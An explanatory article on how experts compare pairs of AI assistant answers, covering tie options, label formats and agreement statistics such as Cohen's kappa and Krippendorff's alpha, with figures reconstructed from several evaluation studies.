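# Expert disagreement and ties in comparisons of AI assistant answers

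## What are experts asked to do when they compare two assistant answers?

Pairwise comparison is one of the main ways to measure how good AI assistants are. A judge reads a request and two candidate answers, A and B, and decides which answer is better or, where the rules allow it, that neither is. The request and its two answers are called a pair, and the judge's decision is called a verdict. Companies and researchers collect thousands of verdicts from the general public and from doctors, lawyers and other professionals, and use them to rank assistants, test automated graders and train new models. Judges can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so anyone who relies on the verdicts needs to know who the judges were and what choices they had.

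In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had practising US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence (an AI tool for clinicians) and three general-purpose models, mostly on questions that other physicians had put to OpenEvidence. The researchers' example of the rating screen shows two answers, each a few hundred words long, to a question about which routine laboratory tests to monitor each year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. Answer A groups the tests under broad headings, then explains plainly why nutritional deficiencies matter and why patients may not notice them. Answer B is a longer list of tests, most with a note on what the test detects or which patients need it, and it includes vitamin A, selenium and bone-density scans, which Answer A lacks.

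B is more complete, and A is arguably clearer. Their medical advice also differs. A's schedule has blood tests every six months in the second year after surgery, while B's has dropped to once a year by then. A's yearly tests include thiamine (vitamin B1) for everyone, but B's include it only for patients with symptoms or risk factors.

On this screen, a physician had to answer five questions: which response is more accurate, which is more useful for care, which has the more authoritative sources, which is easier to verify, and which addresses the question more completely. Each question had a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through "About equal" to "B is much better".

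### The judges

In studies like this one, an expert is a judge the researchers chose for knowledge of the subject. How much these experts know varies a good deal. Feng and colleagues required physicians to have a licence and an active practice, and matched each physician's specialty to the question. OpenEvidence ran the survey and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed it. Just over half of the graders already had OpenEvidence accounts, so the researchers also analysed users and non-users separately.

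Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience and let them skip tasks outside their field. Some studies require much less of their experts. For MT-Bench, an early set of 80 test questions for chatbots, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, counted 58 judges as experts because most were graduate students. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

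An annotator pool is a group of people from which a dataset's judges are drawn, and one dataset can use several pools. Every pair of answers in MultiPref has two verdicts from experts and two from crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that in MT-Bench, the benchmark's own authors judged some of the same items as the recruited experts.

### What the judges see

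Judges normally do not know which model wrote which answer, since a model's reputation could sway them. Even with the name hidden, an answer can reveal its model. Feng and colleagues displayed both answers in identical formatting and, for their main analysis, left out the citations, because the choice and style of sources can identify the vendor. Wording can also identify a model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) noticed in *GDPval*, a test of AI models on professional work, that the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

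Researchers also assign the two answers to positions A and B at random for each pair, so that a habit of favouring the first answer helps no model in the long run. An LLM judge, a large language model that gives verdicts in place of a person, can strongly favour the first answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times, and a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

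*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reproduces a short set of instructions: read the question and both responses carefully, ignore the formatting marks that the spreadsheet leaves visible, and choose "A is Better", "B is Better" or "Tie". Other studies define "better" in more detail. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which compares AI answers about legal documents, gives its LLM judge a ranked list of criteria: correct facts, then completeness, then specifics such as the controlling clause and exact figures. An answer with one wrong fact loses to an answer with none, even if the correct answer is shorter. If a physician applied that rule to the surgery pair and only one answer had an error, that answer would lose however good the rest of it was. The physicians had no such rule. They rated accuracy and completeness separately and never had to weigh one against the other.

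Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend giving judges practice rounds before the real task and dividing long material into small portions, because tired judges make mistakes. They also warn against over-detailed guidelines, because rigid rules can keep judges from using the understanding they bring to the task.

### Label formats

The simplest format is forced choice, in which the judge must pick A or B. Yang and colleagues used it with their lawyers. They wrote in the instructions that they had deliberately left out a tie option to get the most information from every vote, and they told lawyers to follow a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss". A forced-choice label does not show whether the choice was a coin toss. When they had the model GPT-5.4 check their materials, they allowed it to answer "equal", but only for work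 of indistinguishable quality.

Three-label grading adds a tie option, and the instructions can encourage or discourage its use. MT-Bench asked its human judges to use the tie button sparingly. *Inject or Navigate?* instructs its LLM judge to call a tie whenever neither answer is meaningfully better, whether both are good, both are bad, or they differ only in style.

Some systems have a separate label for two bad answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies, had a "both bad" vote. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict Arena votes, they merged "both bad" into the tie label, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones could carry the same label.

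Five-point scales record how strong a preference is. Analysts often fold the five points into three afterwards, and they have to decide what to do with a mild preference. Feng and colleagues did it in two ways, with the second as a check on the first:

| Physician's choice | Main analysis | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| A is much better | A wins | A wins |
| A is somewhat better | A wins | Tie |
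| About equal | Tie | Tie |
| B is somewhat better | B wins | Tie |
| B is much better | B wins | B wins |

So a physician who finds B somewhat better on completeness adds a win for B under one rule and a tie under the other.

MultiPref judges choose among five levels in two steps. They first pick a winner or call a tie, and if there is a winner, they mark it as significantly or only slightly better (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Diverging Preferences*). *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reduces these verdicts to −1, 0 and +1. In machine translation, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*) likewise used a five-point scale, with "About the same" in the middle, and reduced it to three outcomes for part of their analysis.

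Researchers derive some pairwise verdicts from scores or rankings. In HelpSteer2, another public dataset, judges gave each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then turned the difference between two scores into a preference, counting a gap of one point as slight and a larger gap as significant. A tie in such data means that the judge gave both answers the same score, without being asked whether they were equally good. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) ranked three research reports at a time by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with shared medals allowed, and the researchers converted each ranking into three pairwise verdicts.

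### Why compare answers at all

Unlike an arithmetic problem, much professional work has no answer key that a program could use to mark it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a legal brief. The result of the case is a poor guide to the brief's quality, because the result also depends on the facts and on how clearly the law favours one side. The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. But somebody has to write the criteria in advance, and experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to put on a list.

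Comparing two answers does not use the list. The method rests on an idea the psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out in 1927, that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Song and colleagues suggest one reason this might hold for translations: a judge who sees two versions side by side is less likely to penalise a mistake in one and overlook the same mistake in the other.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks at three instructed levels of quality, then had lawyers either compare the answers or score them with a rubric. The answer from the higher level won about 67% of direct comparisons. Under the rubric, it won about 54% of the time, counting tied scores as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. But the higher-level answers also tended to be longer,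 which weakens the result. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which answer was longer and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the margin by which the comparisons beat chance. They add that length may be part of quality in law, where good work often means covering the exceptions.

Comparing two long answers is still not simple, because one may be better in some parts and worse in others. Anyone who had to give one overall verdict on the surgery pair would have to weigh a fuller list of tests against a clearer explanation.

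Checking also takes time. A physician who does not already know which second-year schedule is right has to look up the guideline. The physicians in the study submitted their ratings after a median of 127 seconds, which suggests that most of them relied on what they knew. The lawyers sometimes had source documents of more than 100 pages, and were advised to skim or search them and to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation. Experts in other studies took longer. Those in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and those in GDPval needed over an hour for each comparison, but the stored data don't distinguish verdicts like these from ones reached in two minutes.

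### What happens to the labels

Researchers use the labels to rank models by counting how often each model's answers win against the others'. They also use the labels to check LLM judges. Expert time is expensive (Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' hours at about $48,500), so researchers would like a model to do the grading, and they test it on pairs that experts have already judged. Feng and colleagues tested three general-purpose models as judges, the same three whose answers the physicians were rating.

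The labels also serve as training data for reward models. A reward model learns from human verdicts to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train an assistant to produce answers that score highly. In the common Bradley–Terry version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the scores r_A and r_B of two answers determine the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

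Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the verdicts as well as possible. The formula has only two outcomes, A or B, and none for a tie. *ResponseRank* leaves ties out of both training and testing on MultiPref, where they make up about 26% of the individual verdicts after overlong texts are removed.

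All these uses are easiest with one label per pair, but a pair may have several verdicts. The standard solution is to take a vote and use the majority label, which is the verdict that more than half of the pair's judges gave. Ground truth is the label that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or an automated judge. It comes from the answer key for an arithmetic problem, but for a pair of long answers it is often the majority label. Kraus and Kroll describe the usual procedure as making the most common label the ground truth and throwing the others away.

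Suppose three physicians rate the surgery pair on completeness, and choose "B is much better", "B is somewhat better" and "About equal". If these ratings are reduced to three labels, they become B, B and tie, so the majority label, B, is recorded. An LLM judge that calls this pair a tie is then marked wrong, although one of the three physicians also rated the answers about equal.

Sometimes there is no majority because three judges give three different labels or four split two against two, so the researchers need another rule. When equal numbers of people voted for A and for B, Zheng and colleagues gave half a point to an LLM judge that chose A.

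Kraus and Kroll point out that voting of this kind assumes every item has a single true label and that disagreement only obscures it. The assumption is safe when the task is to count how often a name occurs in a document. In the surgery pair, it may hold for the testing schedule, which a physician can check against a guideline. It is much harder to defend when experts must choose between a fuller list and a clearer explanation.

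## How is agreement counted when one of the labels is a tie?

If one expert picks A and another calls a tie, they disagree, but less sharply than if the second had picked B. Researchers count such cases in several ways, and the choice can move the result by 25 percentage points. In this invented example, two experts judge the same 100 pairs with three-label grading:

| | Expert 2: A | Expert 2: tie | Expert 2: B | Total |
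|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: A | 30 | 8 | 5 | 43 |
| Expert 1: tie | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Expert 1: B | 4 | 8 | 25 | 37 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 37 | 100 |

The experts give the same verdict on 61 pairs (30 + 6 + 25) and different verdicts on 39. Nine of the disagreements are reversals, in which the experts name opposite winners. The other 30, about three-quarters of the disagreements, are tie disputes, in which one expert calls a tie and the other names a winner.

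### Three percentages

Exact-match agreement is the share of pairs on which both experts give the same label, here 61%. A pair that one expert calls a tie while the other picks a winner counts as a disagreement, just as much as a pair on which they pick opposite winners.

Half-credit agreement counts a match as 1, a tie dispute as one half and a reversal as 0. The experts' 61 matches add 61 points and their 30 tie disputes add 15, so their agreement is 76%. Patwardhan and colleagues use this measure in GDPval, where graders compare a model's work with a human professional's. They code a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the human as 0, and define the agreement between two grades H₁ and H₂ as 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

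Decisive-only agreement uses only the pairs on which both experts name a winner. The four corners of the table contain 64 such pairs, and the experts agree on 55 of them, or 86%. Zheng and colleagues report agreement on MT-Bench with and without ties. Leaving ties out reduced the number of votes behind their figure for human agreement on the opening questions from 721 to 479.

### What a judge can gain by calling ties

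Exact-match and half-credit agreement have different chance levels. Two judges who choose among the three labels at random, with equal probability, will match on one-third of pairs, have a tie dispute on four-ninths and reverse each other on two-ninths. Their exact-match agreement is 33%, but their half-credit agreement is 1/3 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 5/9, or about 56%. A half-credit score of 56% may therefore result from random choice, while an exact-match score of 56% is well above the 33% expected by chance.

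Under half credit, a judge who calls every pair a tie without reading it scores higher than one who tosses a coin between A and B. The first judge gets a full point when the other judge also calls a tie and half a point otherwise, so the average score is one half plus half the other judge's tie rate. Against expert 2, who calls 22% of pairs ties, that is 61%, compared with 50% for the coin tosser.

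Giving half credit when only one of two judges calls a tie gives a judge who wants to match a colleague a reason to call ties when unsure. For example, the judge might think there is a 45% chance that the colleague will say A, a 20% chance of a tie and a 35% chance of B. Under exact match, the judge should choose A because it is the most likely label. Under half credit, choosing A scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 on average, while calling a tie scores 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. Naming a winner scores higher on average than calling a tie under half credit only if the colleague is more than 50% likely to name the same one.

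Decisive-only agreement drops every pair that either expert called a tie, and these tend to be the close calls. An expert can also raise the figure by calling more ties. Suppose expert 2 becomes more cautious and switches to a tie on 12 pairs, three from each corner of the table, of which six had been matches and six had been reversals. Decisive-only agreement rises from 86% to 94% (49 of 52), although the experts now give the same label on only 55 pairs. Half-credit agreement stays at 76%, because the half points lost on the six matches cancel those gained on the six reversals.

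Machine translation researchers met the same problem when testing programs that score translations. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 to 1. In one example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program also ties the first four but swaps the order of the last two, so it misjudges one of the 15 possible pairs. A second program scores the translations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it picks a winner in all six pairs that people tied. A version of tau that leaves out ties gives the first program 0.78 and the second 1.0. Exact match, which Deutsch and colleagues recommend instead, gives the first 93% and the second 60%.

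They also showed that a program's developers could exploit the treatment of ties. They sorted the decimal scores of a program called Metric-X into a few bands, so that translations of similar quality often received equal scores. If every translation of a sentence landed in the same band, tau was undefined and the sentence was left out of the average. The program's measured performance improved greatly because many of the hard sentences were no longer counted.

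Exact match can also be unfair to a program that scores to several decimal places. Such a program almost never produces a tie, so it gets nearly every tied pair wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore convert some of its near-equal scores into ties before comparing it with other programs.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected agreement puts the measures on a common scale, where 0 is what the judges' label frequencies alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The best-known version for two judges is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines as

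κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed exact-match agreement, 0.61 in the example. P_e is the agreement expected if each expert kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels without regard to the answers. Expert 1 says A on 43% of pairs and expert 2 on 41%, so both would say A on 0.43 × 0.41 = 17.6% of pairs by chance. The same calculation gives 4.4% for ties (0.20 × 0.22) and 13.7% for B (0.37 × 0.37). Adding the three gives a P_e of 0.357, so kappa is (0.61 − 0.357) / (1 − 0.357), or about 0.39, which means the experts' agreement is 39% of the way from chance to perfect.

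Cohen's original kappa counts all disagreements equally. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalised it to allow partial credit while keeping the correction for chance. Giving half credit for tie disputes produces the linearly weighted kappa. By chance, the two experts would match on 35.7 pairs, have a tie dispute on 33.2 and prefer opposite answers on 31.1. Their expected half-credit agreement is 0.357 + 0.166 = 0.523, and the weighted kappa is (0.76 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523), or about 0.50.

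Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, score LLM judges this way. They explain that without the correction, a judge would score higher by calling ties more often than the people it is measured against. The table below shows the effect for the cautious version of expert 2 and for a judge who always calls a tie.

| Measure | The two experts | Expected by chance | After expert 2's 12 extra ties | Always-tie judge against expert 2 |
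|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 61% | 36% | 55% | 22% |
| Half credit | 76% | 52% | 76% | 61% |
| Decisive-only | 86% | 50% | 94% | No pairs left |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

The always-tie judge's 61% agreement under half credit equals the agreement expected by chance for a judge who uses only that label, so the weighted kappa is 0. The cautious expert's weighted kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.48, even though half-credit agreement hasn't changed.

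The experts agree well about which answer wins, but hardly better than chance about which pairs are ties. They pick opposite winners on nine pairs, when chance alone would produce 31. On another 30 pairs, one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and chance would produce 33 such pairs.

*Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) gives a formula that measures this directly. It merges two of the three labels and computes kappa for the third against the merged pair. In the example, the result is 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.10 for ties. Warrens advises against using the figure for the middle label of an ordered scale, because it means lumping the two extremes together. The 0.10 for ties is still worth reporting, because with verdicts both extremes mean that one answer won.

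### Does a tie lie between A and B?

Half credit assumes that the labels have an order, with a tie midway between A and B. If they have no order, a tie is a third category, and the original kappa is the natural choice. The order makes sense when a tie means that the answers are about equal, but less so if the tie label also covers pairs that a judge could not assess.

Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (a version for several judges) and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" to GDPval because its grades are ordered. The objection is reasonable for Cohen's original kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which ignore order. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered labels, and in 1968 Cohen published a kappa that can count some disagreements as more serious than others.

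The GDPval formula is a linearly weighted kappa without the correction for chance. If two judges use the three labels at the same rates, their half-credit agreement by chance is at least 50%. GDPval's human agreement of 71% is therefore much closer to its chance level than it would seem to a reader who assumed that level was 33%.

Analysts still have to choose how heavily to count a reversal. Quadratic weights, which Warrens describes as the most popular, count a reversal four times as heavily as a tie dispute and raise kappa in the example to 0.58. Warrens proves that when tie disputes are more common relative to chance than reversals, the original kappa is always lower than the linear version, and the linear version is lower than the quadratic.

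Kappa for the same two experts ranges from 0.39 to 0.58 depending on the weights, which makes verbal grades for kappa hard to use. Researchers often follow a 1977 scale that runs from "poor" through "moderate" to "almost perfect", though James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted. Warrens concludes that the same guidelines can't be used for every version of kappa.

### More than two experts

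When three or more judges compare the same two answers, even the raw percentage of agreement needs a definition. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two different randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. If three judges vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees, so agreement on that question is one-third, although two-thirds of the judges chose A.

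In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared 612 pairs of images and could choose either image or a tie. All five agreed on 42% of the pairs and at least four agreed on 66%, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.37. How much the annotators seem to agree therefore depends on which figure a report gives as "the agreement rate."

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts on every pair. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, which is useful when experts skip tasks or some pairs go to extra judges. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

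α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. To find D_o, the analyst matches every verdict on a pair of answers with every other verdict on that pair. Counting each combination in both directions, m verdicts yield m(m − 1) matchings. The analyst gives each matching a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every verdict counts equally. For the verdicts A, A and tie, two of the six matchings are A with A and four are A with a tie. Each counts as one half, so the pair contributes one unit of agreement and two of disagreement. A pair with only one verdict is excluded because there is nothing to match.

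D_e is calculated by pooling all the verdicts and matching them regardless of which pair they belong to. The 100 pairs in the example have 200 verdicts, of which 84 are A, 42 are ties and 74 are B. Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool differ 64.6% of the time. The experts differ on 39% of pairs, so alpha for unordered labels is 1 − 0.39/0.646, or about 0.40. Alpha (0.396) differs slightly from Cohen's kappa (0.393) because it pools the two experts' label frequencies and adjusts for sample size, although James describes the two as equivalent in this simple case.

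For ordered labels, alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between its two labels, and that distance depends on how many verdicts lie between them. In the example, a reversal then counts about four times as much as a disagreement involving a tie, and alpha rises to 0.58, in line with the quadratic kappa. In Krippendorff's own example, which has four observers and some missing values, alpha rises less, from 0.74 to 0.82.

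### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when judges rarely disagree. Suppose two experts each call a tie on 80% of pairs and split the rest evenly between A and B. They would match on 66% of pairs by chance. If they match on 80%, kappa is only 0.41. With the label frequencies in the 100-pair table, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.69.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged whether answers were complete and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.41. Those two numbers imply raw agreement of about 88% and chance agreement of about 79%, so the annotators had little room to do better than chance. The researchers also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.85 on the same answers. AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement and depends less on how common each label is.

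If nearly every label is "no", agreeing on "no" is poor evidence that the judges could recognise a "yes". A low kappa in such cases may therefore be informative, though some researchers treat it as an artefact. Neither the raw percentage nor kappa is enough on its own, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both.

Another remedy is to give a separate figure for each label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who reached 94% agreement on the common label and only 22% on the rare one. Each figure is the percentage of times that, when either judge used the label, the other judge used it too. In the 100-pair table, the experts gave 42 tie verdicts between them. Twelve of these came from the six pairs that both experts called ties, so agreement on ties was 29%,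 compared with 71% on A and 68% on B.

Whether one label dominates can depend on how researchers code the verdicts. Suppose two judges compare a strong model with a weak one. Each prefers the strong model on 90% of pairs, and they give the same verdict on 90% of pairs. If the labels are the models' names, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. If researchers instead label the same verdicts A or B by position, and each model appears equally often in each position, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

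Casu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers for each human annotator, so they used model names as the labels when they computed alpha. They compared six models, which made seven possible labels, including the tie. Spreading the verdicts over more labels lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises alpha, which means their alpha is not directly comparable with one computed from the labels A, B and tie.

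### What a report must state

Readers can interpret an agreement figure only if the report gives the formula, including the weights for a weighted kappa and the distance rule for alpha. The report should also give each judge's tie rate, because the agreement expected by chance and the temptation to tie both depend on it. It should state how many judges saw each pair and whether the figure measures agreement between single judges or between a single judge and a majority label.

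Researchers should explain how they treated ties. If they dropped tied pairs, they should report how many pairs remained. If they turned mild preferences into ties, or merged "both bad" into the tie label, they should report that too, because either step changes the tie rate.

James also recommends reporting a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. The 86% in the example is based on only 64 pairs, and its 95% interval is about 75% to 92%.

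For two judges, researchers can supply most of this information by publishing the three-by-three table. Readers can then recompute every measure in this section from its nine counts.

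## How often do experts disagree, and how much of it is about ties?

When judges may call a tie, two of them typically give different verdicts on between a third and just under half of the pairs of answers they both read. In the studies that report enough detail, about two-thirds of those disagreements are cases where one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In the rest, the judges pick opposite winners. Most of this evidence comes from small groups of graduate students or researchers' colleagues. There is less evidence on experienced professionals, and it suggests that they often pick opposite winners.

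### Graduate students on MT-Bench

The oldest figures are from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each of which has a follow-up. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4, the strongest, to LLaMA-13B, a small model without assistant training. A judge read two anonymous answers to the opening question and voted for A, B or a tie, then voted again on the follow-up. For some questions, such as those in mathematics, judges could also look at a reference solution. The 58 judges cast about 3,000 votes. Each covered at least 20 questions and could skip up to five when unsure.

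Two judges gave the same label 63% of the time on opening questions and 67% of the time on follow-ups. When both judges named a winner, they agreed 81% and 82% of the time. The paper's abstract reports only the agreement without ties, as "over 80%", so a reader could easily conclude that the judges disagreed on fewer than one in five comparisons, when they disagreed on about a third with ties included.

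On opening questions, the two judges agreed in 63% of 721 comparisons, so they disagreed in about 267. Both judges named a winner in 479 comparisons, and they chose different winners in 19% of those, or about 91. In the other 176 or so disagreements, one judge must have called a tie while the other named a winner. These tie disputes make up about 66% of all disagreements. The same calculation gives 63% for follow-up questions. Both results could be off by a point or two because the published percentages are rounded.

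About 21% of verdicts on opening questions and 22% on follow-ups were ties, even though the instructions discouraged them. When one judge called a tie, the other agreed only 43% of the time on opening questions and 53% of the time on follow-ups.

Several features of the study probably raised agreement. Judges could skip questions they found difficult, and many comparisons were between a strong chatbot and a weak one. Judges also saw GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from their own. When asked, they called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If the changed votes went into the data, judges who had moved towards GPT-4 would also have moved towards each other.

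Knowing the benchmark well did not seem to increase agreement much. Its authors, who judged some of the same answers, agreed with one another on 69% of 49 comparisons. That is close to the graduate students' rate, and the sample is too small to show a difference.

### MultiPref's four judges

MultiPref is much larger than MT-Bench, but its design makes a single agreement figure hard to interpret. Two experts and two crowdworkers judge each pair of answers. Of the six possible pairings of these judges, one is two experts, one is two crowdworkers, and four are an expert and a crowdworker. An average over all six therefore mostly measures how well experts agree with crowdworkers. Measuring how often the experts disagree with each other requires using only the two expert verdicts.

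### Professionals in GDPval

The GDPval judges are the most experienced in any of these studies, and they judged the hardest material. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. These professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. The 220 public tasks took a person nearly seven hours each on average, and many of the results were spreadsheets, slide decks or other files. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which.

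Seven models each did every task three times. Three graders judged each attempt, and their half-credit agreement was 70.8%. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task.

It is tempting to subtract this from 100% and say that experts disagree 29% of the time. But half credit counts a tie dispute as only half a disagreement, so the 29% is an average distance between verdicts. Many different mixtures of tie disputes and reversals would produce it:

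| Mixture of disagreements | Tie disputes | Reversals | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reversals | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| Two-thirds tie disputes | 29% | 15% | 44% |
| All tie disputes | 58% | 0% | 58% |

So the graders may have given different verdicts on between 29% and 58% of the comparisons. If their disagreements split in the same proportions as those on MT-Bench, the figure would be about 44%.

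Knowing the graders' tie rate, or how often they called ties, would narrow the range. In every tie dispute, one of the two verdicts is a tie, so the share of comparisons with a tie dispute can't be more than twice the tie rate. The share with different verdicts therefore can't exceed 29% plus the tie rate. If graders called ties 10% of the time, they disagreed on at most 39% of comparisons. The 58% at the top of the range would require a tie rate of at least 29%.

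A second experiment gives some idea of how often the graders reversed each other. The researchers took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's and had other professionals grade the losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but weaker than the human's." The new graders rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% of all ratings in which they chose catastrophic. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better.

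This suggests that reversals were common. GPT-5's reported win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. It lost at least 52%, because the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6%. If new graders reversed 23% of GPT-5's losses and an equal number of its wins, graders would name opposite winners in 24% to 28% of its comparisons. Reversals at that rate would account for most of the 29% average distance, and tie disputes would account for little of it.

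The estimate is probably too high, because the second group of graders couldn't call a tie, and some who chose "model better" might have done so if they could. They could also see from the options how the first grader had voted, which could have influenced them in either direction. And the 29% is an average over all the models, while the 23% is for GPT-5 alone. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that professionals disagree mainly about whether a difference is large enough to count.

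### Colleagues judging short lists of answers

Casu and colleagues report how many disagreements were about ties. They had six recent models answer each of 20 prompts. For each prompt, they arranged the six answers in a circle and paired each answer with its two neighbours, giving 120 pairs across all prompts. Six colleagues, working as unpaid volunteers, judged all the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. The paper sets no standard of expertise for these annotators, so they count as experts only in a loose sense.

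One annotator agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, while those five agreed among themselves at 0.56. The researchers left that annotator out, which slightly raises the agreement they report. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining five was 0.47, and 63% of their disagreements were about ties. The annotators called a tie on 23% of items.

Where both annotators picked a winner, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 and averaged 0.68, and the researchers conclude that the annotators "agree well" in such cases. The other figures suggest weaker agreement. If 0.56 is the exact-match rate, which fits the rest of the data, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner in about 28% of all comparisons, and they picked opposite winners in 16%. Both named a winner in about 63% of comparisons, and they named the same one in about 74% of those. Kappa for the labels A and B would then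 be just under 0.5. The published 0.68 is probably higher because the researchers used the models' names as labels, as they did for alpha.

The researchers did not ask annotators why they called a tie. They say written reasons would have shown how close two answers had to be for each person to call them tied, but that asking for them was too much to expect of volunteers.

### A language model against one native speaker

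People and an LLM judge also disagreed mainly about ties in a three-language comparison. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied how safety training affects the usefulness of answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They compared each model with a copy altered so that it no longer tended to refuse. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more useful, and they checked its verdicts against those of three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese.

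This is agreement between a model and a person, so it can't show how often two people would disagree. But Yoon and colleagues publish enough detail to reconstruct how the verdicts divide in each language:

| | English | Korean | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 53 | 65 | 60 | 178 |
| Both tie | 23 | 10 | 14 | 47 |
| Tie dispute | 18 | 14 | 15 | 47 |
| Reversal | 4 | 9 | 7 | 20 |
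| Total | 98 | 98 | 96 | 292 |

The model's and the native speaker's verdicts differed on 67 pairs, and 47 of these disagreements (70%) were over whether the two answers were tied. When neither verdict was a tie, the two matched 93% of the time in English, 88% in Korean and 90% in Chinese.

Two points weaken this result. The researchers left out a few pairs they considered inherently ambiguous, where disagreement is most likely. The verdicts also don't support their description of the 47 tie disputes as cases in which both sides agree on the better answer but differ on whether it is clearly better. A volunteer who chose "tie" did not say which answer was slightly better, and the instructions reserved ties for answers of indistinguishable quality.

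### Figures counted the same way

The next table puts the results on common measures. Numbers in italics are calculations from the published figures, and some of them are approximate.

| Judges | Exact match | Half credit | Decisive-only | Tie rate | Tie disputes as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, opening questions | 63% | *75%* | 81% | *21%* | *66%* |
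| Zheng and colleagues, follow-ups | 67% | *77%* | 82% | *22%* | *63%* |
| Casu and colleagues, five annotators | 56% | *70%* | *74%* | 23% | 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals | Not reported | 71% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yoon and colleagues, model and native speaker | *77%* | *85%* | *90%* | *24%* | *70%* |

The GDPval professionals can be compared with the other groups only under half credit. Their agreement by that measure is 71%, slightly below the graduate students' 75% to 77% and about the same as the volunteers' 70%. Comparing GDPval's 71% with MT-Bench's exact-match figure of 63% would wrongly suggest that the professionals agree more than the graduate students.

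The professionals agreed no more often than the graduate students did, despite their long experience and more than an hour of work. But they had much more to read and check, so the result doesn't show that expertise makes no difference. A fair test would give both groups the same material.

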